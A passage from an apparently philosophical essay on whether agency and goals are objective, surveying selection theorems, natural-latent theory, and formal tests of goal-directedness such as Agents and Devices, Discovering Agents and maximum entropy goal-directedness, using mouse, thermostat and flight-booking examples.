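| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

The robot switches at *r* = 3, which it would do only if the lever's probability were between about 26 and 36 per cent. The outsider has therefore estimated this probability without watching the lever. With 100 pulls, the robot would switch at 30, which narrows the range to 29.6 to 30.6 per cent. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, he can build a complete simulation of the building.

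A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point, which makes the estimate less exact. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of 0.3 and a robot that achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, this error bound is about 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if, at great enough depth, its success rate stays above some fixed fraction of the best possible. This does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, which need to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues proved that these agents' choices put no useful limit on any single probability.

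They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem may therefore understate how accurate the recovered models can be, at least in small worlds like this one.

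### Weaker assumptions, weaker models

Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and agents that can't see everything, so these agents need a model too. For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate.

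Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that agents do well on average, and treats each test as a bet. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80 per cent of the time. An agent that picks the wrong side with probability *w* loses a fraction 0.75*w* of the best possible success rate, so a 3 per cent loss means it picks the wrong side 4 per cent of the time. To keep these losses small across many bets about the future, an agent has to track whatever determines which side is better.

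The same reasoning shows that some agents need a memory. Suppose the mouse watches somebody carry the cheese into the maze and then walks to a junction that looks the same whichever way the cheese went. If its memory were also the same in both cases, it would choose in the same way and often be wrong in at least one. Nayebi stresses that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks. The mouse need not remember the colour of the walls if no task depends on it.

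An agent that pursues only one goal can manage with much less information about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment would learn about it from being told its optimal policy. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *mⁿ* policies that depend only on the current state. Swapping the labels on the actions shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which one is optimal provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. The result is the same for every non-constant reward.

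Those 46 bits are available only to someone who already knows that the policy works. You can learn about a maze from "left, left, right" scribbled on a napkin only if you know that those turns lead to the exit. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) contains a related proof that, unless we assume a general agent is competent in the real environment, we can construct a false model in which the same policy also performs well. For a product of selection, though, we have evidence of competence that doesn't come from reading a model into its behaviour, since the bacteria's ancestors found enough food to reproduce.

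### What this gives the realist

These theorems support realism about one ingredient of agency. If the robot switches at 3 out of 10 and 30 out of 100, anyone who asks it the same questions will get the same numbers, whether or not they find it helpful to think of the robot as having beliefs. The researchers chose the list of states and actions, so the model is relative to a frame in the mild sense, but given that list, the model's accuracy is a matter of fact.

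These results give much weaker support to realism about goals, because in each case somebody supplied the goal or the task. Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference. Planning takes a world model and a goal and works out a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and tries to work out the goal. Their own method takes a policy and a goal and works out the world model. A policy alone does not determine the goal, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse, which might want cheese or might want to miss it.

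An agent that can pursue any goal it receives may have none of its own. A satellite navigation system contains a map and can plan a route to any address, but nobody thinks it wants to get there. The flight-booking agent may be similar, since it must represent fares, dates and the effect of pressing "buy" to do its job well, but the goal of getting to Lisbon comes from the customer. A reviewer of *Selection Theorems* doubted for a similar reason that "agent" is the right category. Language models trained only to predict text are powerful products of selection, but they don't fit the traditional picture of an agent, so theorems that apply only to agents might miss them.

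Training may well give the booking agent something more permanent, such as a drive to complete whatever task it receives. But the theorems don't imply this, so the evidence would have to come from how the agent behaves in new situations or from what researchers find inside it.

### The giant lookup table

Even the world model may be less of an internal structure than it sounds. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A giant lookup table could list every possible sequence of observations and the next action for each. If somebody copied a perfectly competent robot's answers into the table, the outsider with his questions about the lever would recover exactly the same model from it, even though using the table involves only finding a row and reading the entry, without predicting or comparing anything.

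The table is a test case for the agent structure problem, which is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Wentworth (2022) posed a version of it in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes an attempt to make it precise. Its working hypothesis is that an agent's structure consists of a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of the agent's values for picking the best result. The hope is to prove that a policy that performs well enough in enough different environments must have some minimum amount of this structure.

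The lookup table is an obvious counterexample unless something excludes it. If the mouse can see one of two things at each step, the table needs about 10³⁰ rows for the hundredth step alone. A limit on the length of a policy's description would therefore exclude the table while allowing any shorter program that produced the same behaviour. Testing policies in environments for which the table has no rows could also exclude it. Evolution and training impose both kinds of limit in practice, since no genome or neural network has room for 10³⁰ rows and no training run could fill them in.

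But a short policy needn't be a planner. "Keep your hand on the left-hand wall" will get you out of any maze without loops, and it requires no map and no idea of where the exit is. To exclude rules like this, the environments have to be varied enough that no simple trick works in all of them. Nobody has yet specified how varied that is or defined the degree of agent structure, so there is not yet a conjecture to prove or refute. Those working on the problem say they would be equally excited by a disproof.

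The outcome need not trouble Dennett. The table is enormous, but its behaviour has a short description in terms of goals, and by his test that is enough for a real pattern. For a realist who thinks a goal is something inside the system, the table only imitates an agent. He therefore needs the theorem, or direct inspection of real systems, to show that the things evolution and training produce are different.

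### Do goals have to be inside, or in one piece?

People who accept the argument from selection so far can still reject the idea that an agent is a single thing with its goal stored inside. In *Decomposing Agency*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas (2024) argue that such agents are a special case. They divide agency into goals, situational awareness, planning, and the ability to carry out plans. These come together in humans, so we tend to assume that they must. In a designed system, they could be separate components, some of which might not be agents.

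The flight booking can be divided this way among a traveller who has the goal, a language model that makes the plan, a search engine that finds the fares, and an airline website that issues the ticket. Selection might well favour such arrangements, because a company can sell one good planner to millions of customers with different goals. The theorems about world models fit this account at least as well as they fit the unitary one, since they treat the goal as an input. The traveller and her software together still pursue a goal, because they are aiming for Lisbon and will find another flight if one is cancelled. But the agent's location then depends heavily on where we draw the boundary, which fits the view of Abel and colleagues better than that of a realist who hoped to find one agent per machine.

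In *An Externalist Teleology*, the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea (2021) remain realists, but they define goal-directedness as a relation between a system and a larger structure, or "field", that surrounds and guides it. Its two signs are that the system returns to its course after a disturbance and that it can reach the same end from many starting points. A bacterium in a sugar gradient shows both. It tends to end up near the sugar wherever it starts and however often the current knocks it aside, because the gradient extends over the whole area and keeps guiding it back. In evenly sweetened water, the same cell swims and tumbles just as much but doesn't tend toward any particular place.

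On this view, a bacterium can be goal-directed without any representation of sugar in its chemistry. Observers don't create its goal-directedness either, since the sugar gradient exists whether or not anybody measures it. The view also explains why Wentworth had trouble reading a goal off the cell's reactions, since half of the relation was outside the cell. But it may include too much, because a marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns if you nudge it. The bacterium presumably differs from the marble, and from a grain of sand that stays put in the same gradient, because it has a sensor and a short memory of past concentrations, both of which are inside it.

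This account is harder to apply to people, because no gradient guides a traveller to Lisbon. Babcock and McShea treat a person's wants as larger structures within the brain that guide her thoughts and movements, much as the gradient guides the bacterium. The goal is then inside the person but outside the particular processes it directs. For an AI agent, the corresponding structure might be something that training produced in the network, or it might be the customer's request and the website's error messages. In the latter case, the same network will have a different goal when the next customer makes a different request.

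## The view that "agent" is a natural abstraction

Selection theorems are about what a successful system contains. John Wentworth has also worked on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about the minds that observe such systems. It holds that short summaries can capture most of what matters for predicting the world, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at the same ones. If "agent" is one of these summaries, an alien or an AI that studied mice, companies and software would end up with roughly our concept, even if it used that concept for very different purposes.

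Wentworth said on AXRP that he keeps the two lines of research separate because abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world. He treats the idea that selection will make a mind's internal organisation reflect that structure as a further, substantive claim.

*Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) illustrates the reasoning with a cat chasing a mouse. The movements of single hairs on the cat make no difference to the mouse, because noise soon wipes out their effects. The cat's position and direction have steadier effects, and they would matter to the mouse for many purposes besides escape. In general, most of the detail in an object never reaches distant observers in a usable form. Only a small remainder does, so different minds have similar material to build concepts from. The hypothesis doesn't require every mind to have every concept already. Somebody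 who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick it up from a few examples.

### Words that attach to natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis proposed something similar about language. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. "Green" is fairly natural. "Grue", invented by Nelson Goodman, applies to green things first examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so people's use of the word "green" fits both properties. On Lewis's view, when several properties fit our use of a word about equally well, the word refers to the most natural one. Philosophers call this reference magnetism.

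If "agent" refers to a natural property that roughly fits how people use the word, two communities that use it slightly differently could still be talking about the same property, and both could be wrong about whether thermostats have it. If there is no such property, each community's usage alone determines what its word refers to, and their dispute about whether thermostats are agents is only verbal.

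Lewis held that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. "Agent" would need a long definition, so it is not very natural by this standard. It may count as more natural if a concept is natural when many parts of the world carry the same information about it. Chan and colleagues think cars are probably as natural an abstraction as trees, although philosophers dispute whether artefacts can be natural kinds.

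*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers children's ability to learn a word from a handful of examples as evidence that people share a stock of concepts before they have words for them. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 dots, and a new word could mean any set of them. Each labelled example rules out half the remaining meanings, so a child who considered every meaning equally likely would have to see every picture to learn the word. Children must therefore start with a short list of candidate meanings, and other speakers must have much the same list. But people also have similar brains and needs, so this is weaker evidence that aliens would share our concepts.

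### Temperature as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell make the hypothesis precise by using latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Take a sealed box of air that has settled to an even temperature. Let *X*₁ be the exact state of every molecule in a cubic millimetre near the left wall, and *X*₂ the same for a cubic millimetre near the right wall. A latent Λ is natural over these two chunks if it meets two conditions:

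- Mediation: once you know Λ, the state of one chunk tells you nothing more about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either chunk alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. A cubic millimetre of room air has about 25 million billion molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Collisions have scrambled everything besides temperature that might have linked the two chunks.

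Other summaries fail one condition or the other. A full list of the molecules in the left chunk mediates, but nobody could read it off the right chunk. Whether the temperature is above or below 20 degrees is usually easy to read off either chunk, but it doesn't mediate, because a reading of 27 degrees on the left still gives new information about the right. The temperature itself meets both conditions, because it contains just enough information to mediate and no more than each chunk can supply.

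Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediating variable determines every redundant variable. Suppose Bob's record mediates between the two chunks but doesn't determine whether the air is at 20 or 30 degrees. Given his record, the chunks are independent, so the left could be at 20 while the right is at 30. But the two chunks in this box never differ in temperature, so his record must determine the temperature. More generally, a redundant variable is a function of *X*₁ and also of *X*₂. Given the mediator, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the redundant variable must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so the mediator determines the redundant variable.

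The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits, and each chunk leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, then the mediator leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about that variable.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Quine pointed out that two theories can make all the same predictions with completely different internal workings. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the internals of one can still be translated into those of the other. In their setup, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to what they might observe in two chunks of a system. Each has a latent variable that mediates between the chunks, meaning that the chunks are independent given its value. Without knowing what Bob's latent is, Alice wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work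 out hers.

They prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. If it is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it by the main theorem. Conversely, Bob's latent might be the complete state of either the left chunk or the right chunk, since each trivially mediates. If her latent is guaranteed to be a function of his, it must therefore be a function of each chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

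The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob might track the temperature and the position of one molecule, and Alice couldn't recover that position from the temperature. If both latents are natural, however, each determines the other, and they differ only in the way Fahrenheit and Celsius do.

### The goal of a mouse

We can apply the same test to a goal. Suppose a mouse is equally likely to be a cheese-seeker or a cheese-avoider. On each run through the maze, a seeker goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 and an avoider with probability 0.2. Let *X*₁ be one batch of runs and *X*₂ another. If the mouse's earlier choices don't affect its later ones, the batches are independent once we know its goal, so mediation holds exactly.

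Redundancy depends on how long the batches are.

| Runs in a batch | Uncertainty left about the goal | Chance of guessing the goal wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 20% |
| 3 | 0.41 bits | 10% |
| 10 | 0.07 bits | 2% |
| 20 | 0.006 bits | 0.2% |

Before any runs, the uncertainty about the goal is 1 bit. With one run in each batch, neither the goal nor anything else is a natural latent, because two single runs by the same mouse agree only 68 per cent of the time, so no useful fact can be determined from each run separately. With 20 runs in each batch, the goal is very nearly a natural latent. If another mind expected the same behaviour from such mice, and its concepts accounted for the link between the batches, those concepts would leave at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the goal.

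This applies even to Nozick's Martians, who predict us by physics alone. If a Martian's neuron-by-neuron description of the mouse accounts for everything that links the two batches, it also determines whether the mouse seeks cheese. But the Martian might never work out whether it does, just as he might never look for Dennett's patterns. The theorem shows only that his description contains the information, and he may have no separate concept for it.

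A variable can also pass the test without being a goal. If half the coins in a bag land heads 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent, a coin drawn from the bag gives exactly the same table as the mouse. Its bias is just as natural a latent, but the coin doesn't want anything. We can tell the mouse from the coin by making the batches less alike, for example by having the mouse run through a maze in one batch and dig through sand or press a lever in the other. The movements then have nothing in common except that they lead to cheese, so a variable that links them has to involve the cheese. This is Bennett's reason for saying that an animal wants food, stated in terms of probability.

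Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains. "Wants cheese and usually gets it" and "wants to miss cheese and usually fails" are two labels for the same value of the latent. Natural latents are unique only up to relabelling, so we can't use the theorem to decide which label is right.

### Memory, changed minds and half-built nests

A real mouse's choices can depend on its earlier ones. A mouse that has just eaten may be too full to go after the next piece, so the last run in the first batch helps predict the first run in the second, even for someone who knows the mouse's goal, and mediation fails. Adding the mouse's hunger between the batches to the latent restores mediation, but nobody could infer that hunger from either batch with much confidence, so redundancy fails instead.

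Goals also change. If the mouse has a 1 per cent chance of switching between seeking and avoiding on each run, about 18 per cent of 20-run batches will include a switch, compared with about 87 per cent of 200-run batches. Longer batches average out the mouse's mistakes, but its goal is more likely to change during them.

Unfinished projects pose a similar problem. If a bird has built half a nest by noon, what it does in the afternoon depends on which half it built as well as on its wanting a nest. An AI agent that booked a Tuesday flight yesterday will look for a hotel from Tuesday today, even though the goal "get to Lisbon" doesn't specify a day. So the variable that links the two days is the goal together with the plan.

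One remedy is to leave a long gap between the batches, so that hunger and unfinished tasks no longer connect them. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which one part of a system's state stays fixed over some period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The fixed part should then be an approximate natural latent between the start and the end. The mouse's lasting liking for cheese could link its behaviour in January to its behaviour in February, whereas its aim of reaching the piece by the door might link only one minute to the next. Each of the rival goals that Rajcic and Søgaard suggested for the mouse may be a natural latent over some stretches of behaviour, and an observer who specifies the stretches may get a definite answer about the mouse's goal.

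### Would other minds need the concept of an agent?

Even if a particular goal is a natural latent, other minds may not form a general category of things that have goals. In *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, Ruthenis argues that agency in general is a natural abstraction, and that a sufficiently capable mind would become an agent itself.

Suppose a program has to play a thousand different games. It could learn separate tricks for each, but they would take up a lot of memory and wouldn't help in the next game. Each set of tricks wins its own game, so a compact summary of them all would be a procedure that takes the rules of any game and finds winning moves. A procedure that picks moves because they lead to winning is an agent. Ruthenis thinks every mind faces something like these thousand games in the world. Chemistry, biology and politics all rest on physics, but their objects behave so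 differently that each field needs its own rules, and a mind can't know in advance how many sets of rules it will meet.

Ruthenis supports this with a toy model from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on AI training. Suppose there are 1,000 units of training effort. All of them can go to tricks, divided equally among the games, or 500 can go to a general ability to search for good moves, which adds 5 units to the program's play in every game.

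| Number of games | Tricks only, per game | Tricks and search, per game |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 + 5 = 55 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 |

The tricks work better with ten games, but the search ability works better with a thousand. (These numbers are illustrative.) The earlier paper suggests that the same tradeoff applied in evolution. Plants evolved simple fixed responses, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met.

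The argument depends on variety, but Ruthenis stretches it to claim that even a sufficiently powerful calculator would be under pressure to become an optimiser. Other researchers have objected that a program that only does sums never meets a new set of rules. A sequel, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, gives a less tidy picture of agency, as little more than a collection of rules of thumb for learning new rules of thumb.

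If minds tend to become agents, the world would contain many agents. It doesn't follow that minds will classify other things as agents, but a mind that has to deal with many agents can save effort by learning once what they have in common. Foxes, burglars and chess programs, for example, all tend to look for another way to reach their goal when you block the first one. Someone who knows this can expect the same of the next thing she meets that pursues a goal.

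That gives a mind a reason to form the concept, but "agent" might still fail the two conditions. Suppose the separate parts are signs of agency, such as what a thing does when it meets an obstacle or when its target moves. Redundancy requires each sign, or each modest group of signs, to reveal whether the thing is an agent. The marble in the bowl returns to its course after a nudge, so that sign alone isn't enough. Mediation requires the signs to be independent of one another once we know the thing is an agent. This is doubtful for a category that runs from bacteria to football teams. An agent that learns its way around one obstacle will probably learn its way around others, whereas a bacterium may do neither. "Animal that learns" may therefore be a more natural category than "agent". Wentworth treats agency as the name of a cluster of concepts, including intelligence, optimisation and world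 models. He told AXRP that researchers will have to work these out together, as Newton did with force, mass and acceleration.

Clusters can also change when people build new things. Minivans and pickup trucks are easy to tell apart because manufacturers make few vehicles in between, but they could choose to make more. If engineers build AI systems at every point between a thermostat and an animal, the obvious gap between the two may close for every observer.

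### What the theorems assume

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree about how to divide up what they observe. Chan and colleagues had already raised this problem for Wentworth's earlier definitions, using the positions of two particles, and it also arises in the mouse example. In each of two batches of 20 runs, a seeker gets the cheese about 16 times and an avoider about 4 times, so either batch's count reveals the goal. But we could record the same facts as the total over both batches and the difference between them. The total is around 32 for a seeker and 8 for an avoider, so it still reveals the goal. The difference is around zero, with exactly the same spread for both kinds of mouse, so it reveals nothing about the goal. Under this description, the goal is no longer a natural latent.

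Wentworth replies that the world itself favours some divisions, because physical influences travel from place to place and no creature's senses combine several distant places into a single signal. This seems right for the mouse, since any observer has to live through the first batch before the second. It is less convincing as a general rule, because physicists often usefully describe particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have picked out the same mouse. Because it starts from this shared frame, it doesn't refute Abel and colleagues.

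Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be determined from either of two parts alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Two chunks of air in a room with a hot radiator at one end have no single temperature, and three tosses of a biased coin don't reveal the bias. Similarly, a single neuron's activity may not reveal the mouse's goal, so the goal could be a natural latent over stretches of the mouse's behaviour but not over pieces of its brain.

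*Natural Latents* answers some of the criticisms that Chan and colleagues made in 2023. They objected that important claims had only sketches of proofs, and that the theorems described infinite limits while the concepts we care about work at ordinary distances. For example, the speed of a turning gear matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. The paper supplies proofs, and its error bounds apply to finite cases like the mouse's 20 runs.

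Their point about encoding still holds. The product of two 500-digit primes determines both primes, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time. Similarly, an alien's concepts could determine our concept of an agent even if nobody could carry out the translation.

No theorem shows that most minds will converge on natural latents either. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. A mind that must compress its information will tend to keep the smallest summary that still predicts, and a mind that can't rely on any single input will tend to track what many inputs share. Natural latents fit both descriptions. But these reasons don't explain why concepts should come in separate units. A mind could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or mixtures of the two, and the mathematics Chan and colleagues examined gives no reason to expect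 the unmixed versions. They also suspect that agency is closer to a mathematical concept than to a physical one like "tree", and the theory was built for physical concepts.

### Does pressure depend on who is asking?

Even a good abstraction is useful only for certain questions. Ruthenis points out that whether your front door is open matters to you but not to a taxi driver who needs directions to your house. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) challenged Wentworth on this point, arguing that pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale patterns in a gas, and that it wouldn't be useful to someone who cared only about the position of one molecule.

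Wentworth replied that such a person would be no better off with other summaries. Collisions make the molecule's later position unpredictable without extraordinarily precise measurements, so pressure, volume and temperature already capture everything in her observations that helps predict it. Soto answered that pressure might give her no information about the molecule either. He argued that her senses determine what she can distinguish, and she can choose only how much of that to throw away. He concluded that an observer with different senses could have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed.

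He denied that this matters much for capable minds. In a game where you find out how to win only near the end, you do well to start by gathering resources and information and building general-purpose tools, whatever the winning condition turns out to be. Minds that face problems like this learn many abstractions and can pick up others when they need them. For example, people can't see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras. Soto accepted that the peculiarities of a mind's senses and goals might fade as it becomes more general, but wanted a quantitative argument for how much.

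By the end, they did not disagree in principle. Natural abstractions depend on an observer's senses and perhaps on her goals, but how much they differ between capable observers is still an open question. For "agent", the answer probably depends on what an observer has to deal with. A mind that meets animals, people and companies has good reason to learn what they share, while even a very capable mind that only ever studies gases has no such reason.

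### How far this is from Dennett

Soto drew the parallel with agency himself, taking an agent to be whatever is useful for him to model as having intentions. Observers with different abilities may therefore disagree about which things are agents, although he thinks experience might lead them to agree. Another participant objected that this leaves out the interesting question of why the intentional stance works so well. Almost any mind that modelled gases would come up with pressure, but hardly anyone needs a "centre of America" defined as the point with half the population on either side. On this view, the difference lies in the world, and a science of agency should explain what about mice and people makes goals such good predictors.

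Dennett would agree with most of that, but the test for natural latents is stricter than his. *Real Patterns* allows several rival patterns in the same data to count as real, whereas two natural latents over the same parts always carry the same information.

The theorem doesn't settle the dispute between Ella's two interpreters, because it applies only to people who make the same predictions, and the interpreters sometimes predict her behavior differently. If they agreed on every prediction, and each had found a natural latent, Davidson's comparison with temperature scales would be right after all.

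The larger difference concerns other minds. Dennett can accept that some capable mind might predict people and mice well without grouping them as agents. Such a mind would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it is hard to say how strongly, because the hypothesis covers only "many" or "most" minds. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Wentworth's best guess was that it covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". That would include brains and neural networks but might exclude a Martian designed from scratch.

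## Whether formal measures of goal-directedness give observer-independent answers

Several researchers have tried to calculate whether something is an agent instead of relying on judgement. If everyone who ran the calculation on the same mouse got the same number, it would matter much less whether Martians or other minds would run it at all. But every method so far needs some input from its user. How objective the answers are depends on which inputs change the result, and on whether evidence can show which inputs are correct.

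### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned two of Dennett's stances into rival hypotheses about a system. A device follows a rule that maps what it senses directly to what it does. An agent does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Both descriptions can fit the same machine. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead is purely reactive, but describing it as trying to win at Go is far shorter than listing its weights.

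To choose between the hypotheses, they use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let *D* be the probability that the device hypothesis gave to the system's actual moves, and *A* the probability that the agent hypothesis gave to them. If an observer starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, then

*P*(agent | moves) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

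*D* is a weighted average over possible rules, and *A* over possible goals. Each weight is the probability the observer gave to that rule or goal beforehand.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle can react only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. Described as an agent, it knows the map and wants to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path under the device description (−ln *D*) and the agent description (−ln *A*). A lower value means a better fit, and each difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

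| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. Even the roundabout route looks like an agent's, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The wall-following path looks like a device's, but the observer considered only four goals, and none of them was to stay near walls or away from them. On the random path, giving each move a probability of one in four would have scored 138.6, which beats both hypotheses. The method has no third category, so it still classifies the triangle as a device with 92 per cent probability.

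In another trial, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns around before reaching it and goes to another. The device hypothesis scores 64.5 for this path, where lower is better. The agent hypothesis's score for the same path depends on what the observer assumes about agents. If the observer assumes that an agent never changes its goal, the agent hypothesis scores 92.1, and the odds favor a device by about a trillion to one. If the observer allows for changes of goal, it scores 30.3, and the odds favor an agent by about 700 trillion to one.

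However, the observer who ruled out changes of goal predicted the path much worse than the other. If he had split the agent hypothesis evenly between fixed and changing goals, he would have scored 31.0 at worst, because halving a probability adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, to the score. So including an extra hypothesis hardly worsens an observer's predictions and may improve them a great deal. On the other five paths, allowing for changes of goal made little difference.

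But the device hypothesis should be allowed equally generous assumptions. A device that knew its position could follow a memorised route. An observer couldn't predict its first trip, since every square would be new, but after enough identical trips he could predict the next one equally well from a list of squares and moves or from a goal. To tell the two hypotheses apart, he would have to move a wall or a balloon.

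### Including every hypothesis

An observer could try to avoid choosing hypotheses by including every rule that a computer could follow. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this with Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a rule a weight of 2^−ℓ if its program is ℓ bits long.

The trouble is that some of these programs are planners. Take any goal, add a program that works out the best actions for it, and the result is a rule that leads from what the system senses to what it does. If the planning program is *c* bits long, every agent also appears among the devices, with a weight smaller by a factor of 2^*c*. Therefore

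*D* ≥ 2^−*c* × *A*,

and however long anyone watches, the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed 2^*c* to 1.

The constant *c* depends on the programming language. If planning is a built-in instruction that takes 3 bits, the odds in favor of agency never exceed 8 to 1, even for a mouse that has found the cheese a million times. If planning takes 1,000 bits to write out, the limit is too high to matter. Two observers using different languages could therefore make nearly identical predictions and still disagree about whether the evidence for agency is overwhelming. This is more than a technical accident, because agents are physical systems and a complete list of mechanisms has to include theirs.

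Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing hypotheses for computing time as well as length. This penalty counts the planning done by a device but not the planning assumed by the agent hypothesis, so almost anything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose lowering the weight of a goal of length ℓ from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. That may be a sensible adjustment, but no experiment on a mouse could show that the right factor is 2 rather than 1.5. They don't claim otherwise, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

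### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects to judging agency by how well a goal compresses behaviour. The description of a mouse's single choice between left and right is too short to compress, and a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water only by accident. The paper proposes instead that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

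"Discovering Agents" describes a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. A quarter of the time, the mouse slips and goes the opposite way from what it chose. Choosing right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, and gives it time to learn this. Choosing left now succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese should switch to choosing left, whereas a mouse that goes right out of habit will keep choosing right.

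Further experiments separate ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice. That would show it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal, given some strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to change how any variable works in a way that the agent can respond to. They also assume that the system contains decisions and goals, so a sceptic could still doubt that there are any to find. When two agents want the same thing, such as a person and a robot assistant that shares her goal, the procedure merges them into one agent.

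This test also gives a surprising result for many AI systems. A program that has finished learning by trial and error will usually behave as before if its actions start to have different effects, so the test doesn't count it as an agent, although it does count the training process that produced it. The flight-booking agent probably passes when the changes are small, since it reads error messages and tries something else.

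The verdicts also depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct readings. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint counts as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If the experimenter omits the blueprint, the thermometer counts as the decision. If the experimenter omits the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the goal is to produce a particular thermometer.

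But the three answers differ in a predictable way. When a model omits a goal, the label passes back to whatever directly causes that goal, and when a model omits a decision, the label passes forward to whatever that decision directly affects. Anyone with the full model can therefore work out what the others will find. Abel and colleagues gave no rule for converting one observer's answer about agency into another's, as there is for velocity, and this partly supplies one. It works only from the full model to the smaller ones, because nobody can recover the blueprint from a model that omits it.

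The procedure requires some variables to represent how other variables work, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, point out that the definition leaves open which variables these are. This choice is less harmless, because if someone draws the same causal facts without marking any of these variables, the procedure finds no agent.

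### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), needs no such labels and gives a number instead of a yes or no. It measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's policy by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function.

A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because the observer also needs to know how good the system is at getting what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success. At each level, they take the policy that is as random as it can be while still succeeding that often, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, this policy chooses action *a* with probability

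*P*(*a*) = exp[β*u*(*a*)] / Σ exp[β*u*(*a*′)],

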